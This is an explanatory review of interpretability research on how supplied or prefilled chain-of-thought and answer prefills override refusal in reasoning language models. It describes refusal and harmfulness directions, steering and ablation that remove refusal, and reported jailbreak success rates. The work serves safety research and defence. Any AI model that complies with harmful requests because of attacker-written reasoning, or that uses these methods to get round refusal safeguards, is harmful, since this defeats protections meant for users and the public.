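# How attacker-supplied reasoning overrides refusal inside language models

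## What are the harmfulness and refusal signals, and what counts as supplied reasoning?

Developers train chat models to refuse, or decline to carry out, certain requests, such as those for a defamatory article or help with a weapon. Many current systems are also reasoning models, which work through a request in writing before they answer it. This writing, called the chain of thought or reasoning text, helps on hard problems but also gives attackers something new to tamper with. An attacker who supplies part of the reasoning, or text that passes for it, can sometimes get an answer to a request that the model would otherwise have refused.

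Researchers study this by measuring the numbers a model computes while it reads and writes. One common measurement tracks whether a request is harmful, and another tracks whether the model is going to refuse it. The two usually rise together, and for some time researchers treated them as the same thing.

### How a request becomes an answer

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. At each step the model's only input is the sequence so far, which doesn't record whether the model generated a given token or somebody else put it there. Models internally estimate who wrote the text, but only from the text itself and its surroundings. Researchers measure this estimate with role probes.

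Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process the sequence in a stack of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector (a list of several thousand numbers) called the residual stream. Writing x_i for the vector of token i, and leaving out some technical details, each layer updates it with two additions:

x_i ← x_i + Attention(x_1, …, x_i)

x_i ← x_i + MLP(x_i)

Attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. The MLP, a small neural network, then updates each vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Researchers call the values in these vectors activations.

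Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so text after a request cannot change the activations on that request. For example, the vector for token 50 can depend only on tokens 1 to 50.

Chat software divides the sequence with role tags, special tokens that label text as system, user, reasoning, answer or tool output. With a reasoning model, the user's request comes first, then the reasoning, then the final answer, with tags at each boundary. These boundaries are convenient places to take measurements. For example, *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) takes them at the end-of-instruction tokens, which close the request, and at the end-of-think token, which closes the reasoning.

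### Directions, steering and ablation

A request about explosives and a request about cake produce different activations. The simplest way to find what differs systematically is to average. Researchers run a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the residual stream at one layer and one token position, and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The vector r points from the average harmless activation towards the average harmful one. Researchers call r a direction, and they call the method for finding it difference of means. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, a vector of length 1. The projection of an activation x onto the direction is the number x · r̂ (multiply the matching entries and add the results). It measures how far x lies along the direction.

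Projection only reads the activations. Two other operations change them, to see how behaviour responds. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, where the experimenter chooses the number a:

x′ = x + a r

Ablation removes the direction by subtracting the projection:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Suppose the residual stream held two numbers instead of thousands, with a harmful average of (6, 3) and a harmless average of (2, 0). Then r = (4, 3), which has length 5, and r̂ = (0.8, 0.6). A new request with activation (6, 2) has a projection of 6 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 6.0. The harmful average projects to 6.6 and the harmless average to 1.6, so the new request looks harmful. Steering with a = −1 moves the activation to (2, −1), whose projection is 1.0. Ablation subtracts 6.0 × (0.8, 0.6) from the original activation and leaves (1.2, −1.6), whose projection is 0.

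A second direction, ŝ = (0.6, −0.8), is at right angles to the first. The original and ablated activations both have a projection of 2.0 onto ŝ. Ablating the first direction therefore leaves the projection onto the second unchanged, at least until later layers process the changed activation. In the same way, a model could in principle lose its refusal signal and keep its harmfulness signal.

Researchers compare two directions by the cosine between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost always close to right angles. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, puts the chance value at 0.012 for OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, so a cosine of 0.1 is small but still about eight times the chance value.

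### The refusal direction

The standard account of refusal predates the widespread use of reasoning models. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, none of which wrote out reasoning before answering. For each model, they averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and each template token after the instruction. This produced many candidate directions, and they kept the one that worked best on separate validation examples.

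Arditi and colleagues then ablated the direction while each model responded to 100 harmful instructions. The models normally refused nearly all of these, but with the direction ablated they refused fewer and gave unsafe answers. The researchers also added the direction while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those. For example, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. They concluded that this one direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

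*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that in Qwen3-14B, a newer model, harmful requests also have larger projections onto the direction than harmless ones when the reasoning text is left out. The gap is widest in layers 25 to 35.

However, the models refused almost all of the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two sets might represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two.

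### Harmfulness as a separate signal

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, added harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. They looked at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, after the template tokens that close the user's turn.

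At the last token of the instruction, activations grouped by harm, with accepted harmful requests close to refused harmful ones. At the last token of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model was about to accept or refuse, with accepted harmful requests close to accepted harmless ones. A difference of means at the end of the instruction gives what Zhao and colleagues call the harmfulness direction, and the refusal direction comes from the end of the prompt. They report a cosine of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2.

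Steering along either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone cannot show that the directions have different functions. Zhao and colleagues therefore built a "reply inversion" test. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and required it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

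This evidence is good but ambiguous. When Zhao and colleagues presented the work online, a commenter objected that answering "No" is not a true refusal, since a model that refused would not answer the question at all. On that view, the test might even count against the claim that the refusal direction controls refusal. They accepted that the direction may be fairly shallow, mostly raising the odds of refusal words in whatever form the context calls for. An unchanged "No" could therefore mean that the harm judgement was unaffected, or only that the direction promotes words like "no". One of their examples fits the shallow account. Adding the refusal direction for a harmful request changed the answer from the normal "Certainly" to "No". If the direction carried a judgement of harm, adding more of it should have reinforced the "Certainly".

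Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal) lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Zhao and colleagues built a detector on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 that caught 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion techniques, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier.

Later work has mostly supported the split between harmfulness and refusal. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found it in five model families but not at every depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are closely aligned around layer 12 and diverge in the late layers, from about 20 to 28. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes the two as partially distinct in longer conversations, with harmfulness easier to read. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine of 0.16 between the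 harm and refusal readings.

*Knowing without Acting* (2026) suggests that the harm signal normally triggers refusal, but only if components later in the model are intact. The researchers steered Qwen2.5 and Mistral models towards reading prompts as harmful. When the steering worked, the models refused in more than 93% of cases. The researchers then switched off the attention components that carry refusal and increased the harm signal again, this time much more strongly, but the models did not refuse.

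The harmfulness direction has weaknesses as a measuring tool, because the causal evidence for it is firmer in some models than in others. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the reply inversion test, steering along the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it flipped 23% at first, but none in a stricter test that compared the harmfulness direction with random directions at equal strength.

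If the harmful examples tend to end differently from the harmless ones, say with or without a full stop, then a direction computed at the last token will partly record punctuation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the identity of the final token explained the harm readings in 71 of 75 training runs, which suggests that the problem is common. The readings do seem to reflect something besides the ending, since those from models with the same training recipe still correlated at 0.74, across most recipes, after the researchers corrected for the final token. Even so, a raw harmfulness score calls for some caution unless the experimenters matched the endings of their prompts.

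### More than one refusal direction

More than one direction can control refusal, so the "single direction" in the title of the 2024 paper is not a full description. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found cones of directions, in which any mixture with non-negative weights also controls refusal. They also showed that removing one direction can alter the effect of another, even when the two are at right angles, because later layers respond to the change.

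Different reasons for refusing also have different directions. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 categories, including unsafe requests, requests with missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities. Cosine similarities between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet steering along any of the 11 raised refusals in much the same way, on both harmful and benign prompts. The refusals differed mainly in style, with some directions producing moral objections and others short expressions of confusion.

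The main steering results in that study come from strengths at which the models refused nearly every prompt, including benign ones, so any differences would be hard to see. The ablation results are more informative. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts that called for refusal on other grounds.

Wang and Miehling (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They look for the smallest number of dimensions needed to control a behaviour reliably. One is enough for safety refusals, although several distinct directions work about equally well. For refusals in general, even five are not enough. A single direction can therefore control safety refusal reliably without accounting for all of it.

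Labunets (2026) suggests in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* that refusal occupies so few dimensions because of the training data. Refusals in such data tend to open with the same few phrases, and this repetition coincided with a concentrated refusal signal in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. Training on more varied openings could spread the signal out and make it harder to remove, though this evidence comes from a case study of one small model. Size may also matter, since a comparison of four models in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) suggests that larger models use more dimensions.

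A drop in a model's activation along the refusal direction is good evidence that an attack has weakened refusal. A steady activation is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because the change may lie in a direction nobody measured. These measurements are harder to interpret in reasoning models, whose refusals depend partly on the reasoning text itself, as Yang and colleagues found.

### What a probe can and cannot show

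A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. It usually computes a weighted sum of the activations, w · x + b, and converts it into a probability. You can also make a probe by projecting activations onto a difference-of-means direction and applying a cut-off. In the two-number example, a cut-off halfway between the averages would be 4.1, so the new request, at 6.0, would count as harmful.

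A probe that does well on new examples shows that the information is present in the activations and that a simple formula can extract it, but not that the model uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) says that probing measures "information availability in a representation, not causal use". In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date the heyday of probing to 2016–2019 and say that researchers still need to be careful about what the presence of information proves. A 2021 technique called amnesic probing tested for use by removing the information a probe had found and checking whether behaviour changed. As *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts, a probe's accuracy turned out to be an unreliable guide to how much the information mattered.

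*SafeDepth* (2026) studied models that select which of their layers to run. A probe at layer 16 ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about 95% of the time, yet changing the decision about one later layer could turn a refusal into compliance. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) found that harm probes worked well across model families, while the performance of refusal probes varied.

The most detailed case is OLMo-3, whose activations carry a broad range of moral content beyond harm. Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of that content between matched pairs of requests and measured how far the model's responses shifted. As the copied part grew from 1 direction to 16, the effect on moral judgements rose from 5% to 66% of the effect of a full copy. The effect on refusal reached 27% at three directions and then levelled off at about 24%, roughly what copying the harm direction alone could achieve.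 The model's moral judgements appear to depend on information that mostly doesn't affect its refusals. With only 42 pairs, though, the uncertainty range for the gap between the two effects includes zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal did depend on the broader moral content.

To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They also need a control, such as an equally large change in a random direction, because any big enough disturbance can change what a model does.

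### Where the attacker's text sits

The most useful way to sort attacks on a model's reasoning is by where the text sits in the token sequence and who writes it.

| Kind of text | Position in the sequence | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Forged reasoning | In a user message or tool output | The attacker, in the style of the model's own thinking |
| Prefilled reasoning | In the model's reasoning section | The attacker, after which the model continues |
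| Induced reasoning | In the model's reasoning section | The model, in response to a request designed to shape the reasoning's content or length |
| Answer prefill | At the start of the final answer | The attacker, after which the model continues |

Supplied reasoning is reasoning written by the attacker, and it can be either forged or prefilled. Forged reasoning has a user or tool role tag and resembles the model's thinking only in style, while prefilled reasoning occupies the place where the model's own thinking belongs.

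Both forms of supplied reasoning can work. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the AI-testing company Giskard in which fabricated reasoning led models to treat safety checks as already passed. Reblitz-Richardson tested prefilled reasoning by giving GPT-OSS-20B an opening analysis that argued for complying. The model then complied with 6 of 10 requests it had consistently refused, and with 5 of the 10 in a repeat. This sample is very small and covers only one model.

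Induced reasoning is different because the model writes all of it, and the attacker influences it only through the request. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, long stretches of harmless reasoning weaken the refusal signal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studies answer prefills, which contain no reasoning and work on models that do not reason. They are a useful comparison because they show what happens when an attacker writes some of the model's words without offering any argument.

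The position of an attacker's text also determines which measurements it can affect. Prefilled reasoning and answer prefills come after the request, and tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. These attacks therefore cannot alter the harmfulness reading at the last token of the instruction or the refusal reading at the template tokens just after it. They can only change later readings, in the reasoning or the answer. If an experiment finds that the harm signal "survived" a prefill, the result is informative only if the researchers took the reading after the attacker's text. Forged reasoning inside the user's message can come before both measurement positions, so it can shift both readings.

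## Does a reasoning model's refusal depend on what its reasoning says?

Prefilled reasoning comes after the user's request, so it can change the answer only if the answer depends on the reasoning text. A model might instead decide to refuse while processing the request, then write reasoning that only reports that decision. An attacker would then gain little by replacing the reasoning.

The evidence suggests that a model's refusal depends partly on its reasoning. The request alone usually determines whether the model will refuse, but changing the reasoning can reverse the outcome, even for some requests the model would normally refuse.

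### Same request, different reasoning

Researchers can test whether reasoning affects refusal by having a model reason about the same request several times and checking whether its answers depend on the reasoning that preceded them. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) did this with four open models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*. DeepSeek trained two of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (R1-Llama-8B) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (R1-Qwen-7B), to imitate the output of its much larger R1, a method called distillation. Qwen3-8B also learned to reason from a larger model. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning and taught it to consult safety policies as it reasons.

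For each prompt, a model wrote five reasoning traces (separate samples of reasoning text) and then five answers after each trace, for up to 25 answers. A judge model scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full, specific compliance, without seeing the reasoning. The main dataset has 1,946 prompts from five safety benchmarks. GPT-OSS-20B refused so many that the researchers added 500 borderline prompts for this test, bringing the total to 2,446.

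Write s_i for the scores of all the answers to prompt i, and s_ij for the scores of the five answers that followed trace j. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared two averages of the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores spread around their mean:

Spread given the prompt = average over prompts of SD(s_i)

Spread given the prompt and trace = average over prompts and traces of SD(s_ij)

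They illustrate the comparison with a prompt that has two traces. Every answer after the first trace scores 0, and every answer after the second scores 1. Across both traces, the scores have a mean of 0.5 and each lies 0.5 from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5. Within each trace, the scores are identical, so the standard deviation is 0. This difference shows that the trace determined the outcome. If each trace had led to refusal and compliance about equally often, both standard deviations would have been close to 0.5.

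In the experiment, the spread fell for all four models once the trace was fixed:

| Model | Mean score | Spread given the prompt | Spread given the prompt and trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The design supports a causal conclusion. All the answers to a prompt start from the same request, so the activations on that request are identical. If answers differ systematically between traces, the difference must come from something after the request.

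However, part of the drop comes from the sample sizes, because five answers tend to look more alike than 25 from the same source. If one answer in 20 complied regardless of the reasoning, the expected standard deviation would still halve, from about 0.18 over 25 answers to 0.09 over five. The averages for the two R1 models also fall by about half, so they are weaker evidence than they appear. Sample size explains much less of the result for GPT-OSS-20B, whose spread fell to about a fifteenth, because it could shrink the spread by a factor of about 2.5 at most.

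Individual prompts give clearer evidence. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts whose scores varied widely overall but hardly at all within a trace, and sampled ten answers per trace. One prompt asked GPT-OSS-20B for a social media post calling for a ban on surrogacy. The model complied after two of the five traces, with average scores of 1.00 and 0.95, and refused all ten times after each of the other three. R1-Llama-8B showed the same pattern on a plainly harmful request for help with identity theft, with average scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. Such clean splits between traces would almost never occur by chance.

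The experiment is less informative about requests that a model refuses every time, which are the ones that matter most to an attacker. When all 25 answers are refusals, there is no variation to explain. The refusal might have been fixed before the reasoning began, or the reasoning might have led to it all five times.

### How much the request settles in advance

Other experiments suggest a smaller role for the reasoning. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-8B and two other open models. They trained probes to predict from the activations at the first reasoning token whether the model would end up refusing or complying. Given a pair of prompts, one refused and one complied with, the probes correctly picked the refused one 84% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes given only the identity of that first token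 did little better than guessing.

Ri and colleagues also sampled 32 answers per prompt with reasoning and 32 without. Depending on the model and the type of prompt, 70% to 97% of prompts had the same majority outcome with and without reasoning. Between 15% and 34% of reasoning traces switched at least once between sentences leaning towards refusal and sentences leaning towards compliance, but 71% to 92% of these switches made no statistically significant difference to the answers. The switches that did make a significant difference nearly always moved the answers in the direction the text suggested.

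A similar pattern appears in questions unrelated to safety. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), on easy tasks such as spotting anachronisms, probes could predict the final answer almost perfectly from activations taken before the reasoning began. They did much worse on logical deduction, where reasoning improved the models' accuracy most. By analogy, there may be less for the reasoning to work out when a request is flagrantly harmful than when it is borderline.

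These results are compatible with the variance experiment because the probes compare different prompts, while the variance experiment compares different traces for the same prompt. Suppose a model always refuses 45 of 100 requests, always answers another 45, and refuses the remaining ten half the time, depending on the trace. A probe that used only the request could predict about 95 of the 100 outcomes correctly, even though the outcome would depend on the reasoning in all ten uncertain cases.

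Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured this division directly for a related decision. They studied prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. They replayed each episode up to the point where the agent first read the planted instruction, and then let it continue several times. Writing p for the probability that the agent obeys from a given starting point, and ȳ for the overall rate of obeying, the share of the variation that the starting point explains is:

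V = Var(p) / (ȳ(1 − ȳ))

In the imaginary set of 100 requests, Var(p) is 0.225 and ȳ is 0.5, so V = 0.225 / 0.25 = 0.9. For an agent built on Qwen3-8B, Jia and colleagues found that V was 0.91 without reasoning and 0.62 with it, after correcting for the small number of repeats. With reasoning, a substantial part of the decision was therefore made later, though the starting point still explained most of the variation. The experiment measured whether the agent followed a planted instruction, not whether it answered a harmful request, so the exact values may differ for refusal.

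Probe results like those of Ri and colleagues also need careful interpretation. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that activations just before a word must contain whatever the model needs to produce it. In its experiments, probes could not predict the final answer sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, but did well one token before. A probe can therefore succeed by detecting the next few words rather than a decision. This problem is less direct at the first reasoning token, which comes long before the final answer. But the probe could still be detecting how the trace is about to open, and in R1-Llama-8B the opening sentence alone can determine the outcome.

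More importantly, an early signal could affect refusal through the reasoning. A signal that forms when the model reads the request might lead it to write reasoning that argues for refusal, and that reasoning might then cause the refusal. A probe would predict the outcome before the model wrote any reasoning, but replacing the reasoning would still change the outcome.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found evidence consistent with this possibility in models choosing whether to call an external tool. A probe could often predict the choice before the model had written any reasoning. Steering the model's activations along the corresponding direction reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning often justified the new choice. The reasoning may only have rationalised that choice, or it may have helped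 produce the new action. Researchers need to change the reasoning and the activations separately to find out which.

### Changing the activations and the text separately

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang and colleagues computed two refusal directions in R1-Llama-8B, one at the end of the instruction and one at the end of the reasoning. They used 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones. They then tested the model on 100 other harmful requests, all of which it normally refused.

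Researchers steered the model away from refusal in some conditions and left its activations alone in others. They also varied the reasoning text, so that the model answered after its original reasoning from a normal run, after no reasoning, or after new reasoning it had written under steering.

| Steering direction | Reasoning text | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| From the end of the instruction | Original | 39% |
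| From the end of the reasoning | Original | 43% |
| From the end of the instruction | None | 70% |
| From the end of the instruction | New, written under steering | 94% |
| None | New, written under steering | 48% |

Steering reversed fewer than half of the refusals when the original reasoning was kept. That reasoning came from runs that had ended in refusal, and a published example includes a discussion of the harm, a decision to decline and a plan for the reply. Without the original reasoning, the same steering produced 70% compliance. When the model could write new reasoning under steering, compliance rose to 94%, close to what steering achieves in models that do not reason.

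The final row is the most relevant to supplied reasoning. The researchers replaced the model's original reasoning with the reasoning it had written under steering, then turned the steering off. Only the reasoning text differs from the first row, yet compliance rose from 0% to 48%. This is direct evidence that the text can change whether the model complies, and it covers requests that the model normally refuses, for which the variance experiment provided little evidence. The setup resembles prefilled reasoning, except that the text came from the same model under steering and not from an attacker.

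Yang and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on both the activations and the reasoning text. Steering the activations while keeping the original reasoning reversed 39% of refusals, replacing the reasoning without steering reversed 48%, and doing both reversed 94%. Replacing the text changed the outcome even without steering, so the text does more than report a decision made elsewhere. But it doesn't determine the decision alone, because with the new reasoning in place, turning off the steering cut compliance from 94% to 48%.

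The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern. With 100 requests, sampling error alone is about ten percentage points in either direction. The judge agreed with human labels on 86% of 50 responses, and it labelled 16% of the refusals in that set as compliance. The gap between 39% and 43% is therefore too small to be meaningful, and the 48% may include some refusals. The 39% and 43% are also the best results across the layers the researchers tried.

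It is also unclear which part of the new reasoning caused the effect. The researchers noticed that ethical objections were prominent in the original traces and absent from the new ones, but they didn't check this across all the samples or test whether removing the objections would raise compliance. In one of their published examples, the new trace already contains a paragraph-by-paragraph plan for the requested article. A model that continues from such a plan may comply because most of the work is done, without having accepted any argument that the request is acceptable.

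### The missing comparison

The 70% is hard to interpret because the experiment didn't test the unsteered model with its reasoning removed. Removing the reasoning might by itself account for some of that compliance. If, for example, it made the unsteered model comply with 31% of the requests, adding the 39% from steering would give 70%. The two effects could then explain the result even if the original reasoning had not been counteracting the steering.

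Two other studies tested the same model without reasoning, and both suggest that the missing figure is low. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the model failed to refuse on three benchmarks. The rates were 32.3% on StrongREJECT, 65.0% on HarmBench and 71.1% on WildJailbreak with reasoning, and 3.6%, 10.2% and 27.0% without it. WildJailbreak's requests use disguised or manipulative wording, so the other two benchmarks are closer to the plain requests that Yang and colleagues used.

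In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) forced a reasoning model to answer after an empty reasoning section, which raised its share of safe responses on StrongREJECT from 46.6% to 99.7%.

These are imperfect substitutes for the missing condition, because the requests and judges differ. Using two different judges, Chen and colleagues report StrongREJECT failure rates of 32.3% and 52.9% for this model with reasoning. Still, the results all agree in direction, and for plain requests the rates without reasoning are around 10% or lower. The missing figure is probably much too low to explain the jump from 39% to 70%. Steering most likely accounts for most of the 70%, and the original reasoning probably did limit its effect. Running the unsteered model on the same 100 requests without reasoning would settle the question.

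Removing the reasoning made the ordinary model refuse more often but the steered model refuse less often, probably because the effect depends on what the reasoning says. Yang and colleagues used only requests that the model had refused, so the reasoning they removed supported refusal. On the full benchmarks, much of the reasoning leads towards compliance, so removing it makes refusal more likely.

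Jiang and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they rated the reasoning and answers of R1 and its distilled versions separately on StrongREJECT. About 4% of answers were unsafe when the reasoning was safe, and about 61% when it was unsafe. This is only a correlation, since a difficult request could make both the reasoning and the answer unsafe. The amount of reasoning does not seem to explain the pattern by itself. R1-Llama-8B's share of safe responses rose from its normal 46.6% to 98.1% when they replaced its reasoning with one short, neutral thought, and to 61.3% when they forced it to reason for longer than usual.

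### What it means for text and activations to share a decision

A model can use text only by computing activations from it, so the distinction between text and activations can mislead. When Yang and colleagues replaced the reasoning, they also changed the activations at every token of the reasoning and the answer. Their conclusion is, more precisely, that part of the refusal comes from how the model processes the request and part from how it processes the reasoning that follows. Steering shifts the activations along only one direction, so it can leave much of the reasoning's contribution intact.

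Steering would fall short in this way if the refusal signal in the reasoning pointed in a different direction from the one at the end of the request. Yamaguchi and colleagues found signs of this when they computed two refusal directions for each of their four models, one from the tokens at the end of the prompt and one from all the tokens of the reasoning. The cosine similarity between the two was generally low.

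They then ablated each direction and had the models reason and answer again. On 24 requests that all four models normally refused, ablating the reasoning direction in R1-Llama-8B raised the average score to 0.89, while ablating the end-of-prompt direction raised it to only 0.29. In the other three models, scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.82, and ablating the end-of-prompt direction raised them slightly more. The difference between the directions can't fully explain the R1-Llama-8B result, because the direction Yang and colleagues took at the end of the reasoning did hardly better than their other one.

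Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that ablation works less reliably on reasoning models than Arditi and colleagues had found for models that do not reason. That is fair for the 24 hardest requests, but ablation looks more effective on the full test set of 487 prompts. On that set, GPT-OSS-20B's refusal rate fell from 93.4% to 3.5% with the reasoning direction and to 7.0% with the end-of-prompt direction. Some of the low compliance scores on the hardest requests also reflect breakdowns rather than refusals. When the researchers ablated the end-of-prompt direction in GPT-OSS-20B, about 40% of its reasoning traces for those requests never finished, and they scored these as zero. The finished traces led to high compliance scores.

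The ablation also made the models worse at competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and a set of difficult reasoning problems. Scores fell in all but two cases, typically by 5% to 30% of their original level. The same technique does little damage to models that don't reason. Refusal in reasoning models therefore seems to share some mechanisms with general reasoning, although scores might also have fallen because the ablation disturbed thousands of reasoning tokens and not just a short answer.

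In R1-Llama-8B, steering with a direction from the end of the instruction gave 94% compliance when the model could write new reasoning, while ablating a direction from nearly the same place gave an average score of only 0.29. Differences in method could explain the gap. Ablation stops at a projection of zero, whereas steering can push the activations well past it, towards those of harmless requests. The directions also came from different comparisons. Yang and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones, so their direction may have combined the harmfulness and refusal signals. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared requests that the model refused with requests that it answered, all from safety benchmarks. The 94% therefore applies to one kind of intervention and doesn't show how much any single refusal direction controls.

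The evidence that refusal is jointly held also comes mainly from one distilled model with 8 billion parameters, R1-Llama-8B. DeepSeek documents no separate safety training for its distilled models, so this one may have learned to imitate R1's safety reasoning without that reasoning having its full effect on the answer. GPT-OSS-20B may depend more on its reasoning, given its training and the spread of only 0.003 that remained once its trace was fixed. However, that figure applies to reasoning the model wrote itself under normal conditions, and an attacker's reasoning might not have the same influence.

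## Does the model still register harm when its words have been written for it?

Changing a model's reasoning text can turn a refusal into compliance, as Yang and colleagues showed in R1-Llama-8B. The new text might lower the model's internal harm signal, so that the model treats the request as harmless, or the signal might stay high while the model complies anyway.

Text placed after the request cannot alter the harm signal the model has already computed over the request, but it might stop the model from acting on that signal. Experiments suggest that when the start of an answer is prefilled, models comply mainly because they continue the existing text. However, those experiments used small models that don't reason. The little evidence from inside reasoning text suggests that the measured harm signal can fall there.

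### What later text cannot change

Each attention layer contains several units, called heads, that work in parallel. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, write the output of one head for token i as:

Head(x_i) = Σ_{j ≤ i} A_ij W x_j

Here A_ij is the share of attention that token i gives to token j, and W is a fixed matrix. The sum stops at i, a restriction called causal masking.

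The restriction holds in every layer. If every vector entering a layer depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so does every vector leaving it, because neither the attention sum nor the MLP brings in later tokens.

A short sequence shows what this means for an attack. The middle column follows the layout in *J-Anchor* (2026), a study of answer prefills.

| Position | Answer prefill | Forged reasoning after the request |
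|---|---|---|
| 1 | User tag | User tag |
| 2–5 | Request | Request |
| 6–7 | End-of-turn tag, assistant tag | Attacker's text |
| 8–9 | Attacker's text | End-of-turn tag, assistant tag |
| 10 onwards | Model's own words | Model's own words |

The answer prefill leaves the tokens at positions 1 to 7 unchanged, so the harm reading at position 5 and the refusal reading at position 7 are the same with and without the attack. Prefilled reasoning works the same way, with a reasoning tag before the attacker's text.

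Forged reasoning leaves only positions 1 to 5 unchanged. The last token of the user's message is now at position 7 and the last token of the prompt is at position 9. Both come after the attacker's text, so readings at either position can change. If the forged text came before the request, the activations on the request could change too.

The harm signal may have less influence on later tokens even if it is unchanged. A token after the attacker's text gets information about the request through attention, and its attention weights add up to 1 across all the tokens it can attend to, including the attacker's. Causal masking guarantees that the harm signal is still available, but researchers have to test whether later tokens use it.

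### Compliance with a strong harm signal

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Alex Kwon, an independent researcher, prefilled the answers of four small chat models with a short affirmative opening. Kwon trained a harm probe for each model on plain harmful and harmless requests, using activations at the last token of the prompt. Each probe's scores run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

| Model | Refusal without prefill | Refusal with prefill | Harm score when the model complied | Harm score on harmless requests |
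|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 | 0.048 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 | 0.044 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 0% | 0.907 | 0.122 |

In a sample of 50 responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B under attack, 48 were not refusals, and 45 of those 48 contained coherent harmful material. The attack was somewhat less effective on larger models, reducing the refusal rate from 98% to 24% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium.

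For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Kwon also compares the score of 0.975 on requests the model complied with to a score of 0.966 on requests it refused. This comparison is weak evidence because the scores were expected to be close. The model refused almost no requests under the prefill, so the "refused" group consists of harmful requests run without it. The two groups come from the same source and probably overlap heavily, and the prefill cannot affect the probe's input. The high scores are more informative, because they show that the model registered the harm in the requests it went on to answer.

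The probe may not be detecting harm. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last token of the prompt group mainly by whether the model is about to refuse. A probe trained there on harmful requests, nearly all of which the model refuses, might therefore detect an upcoming refusal instead. Kwon's results on harmless requests with alarming wording are evidence against this. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59% of them, yet their average harm score was only 0.23. Alarming words don't explain the high scores of harmful requests either, because requests without such words scored 0.982 and those with them scored 0.983.

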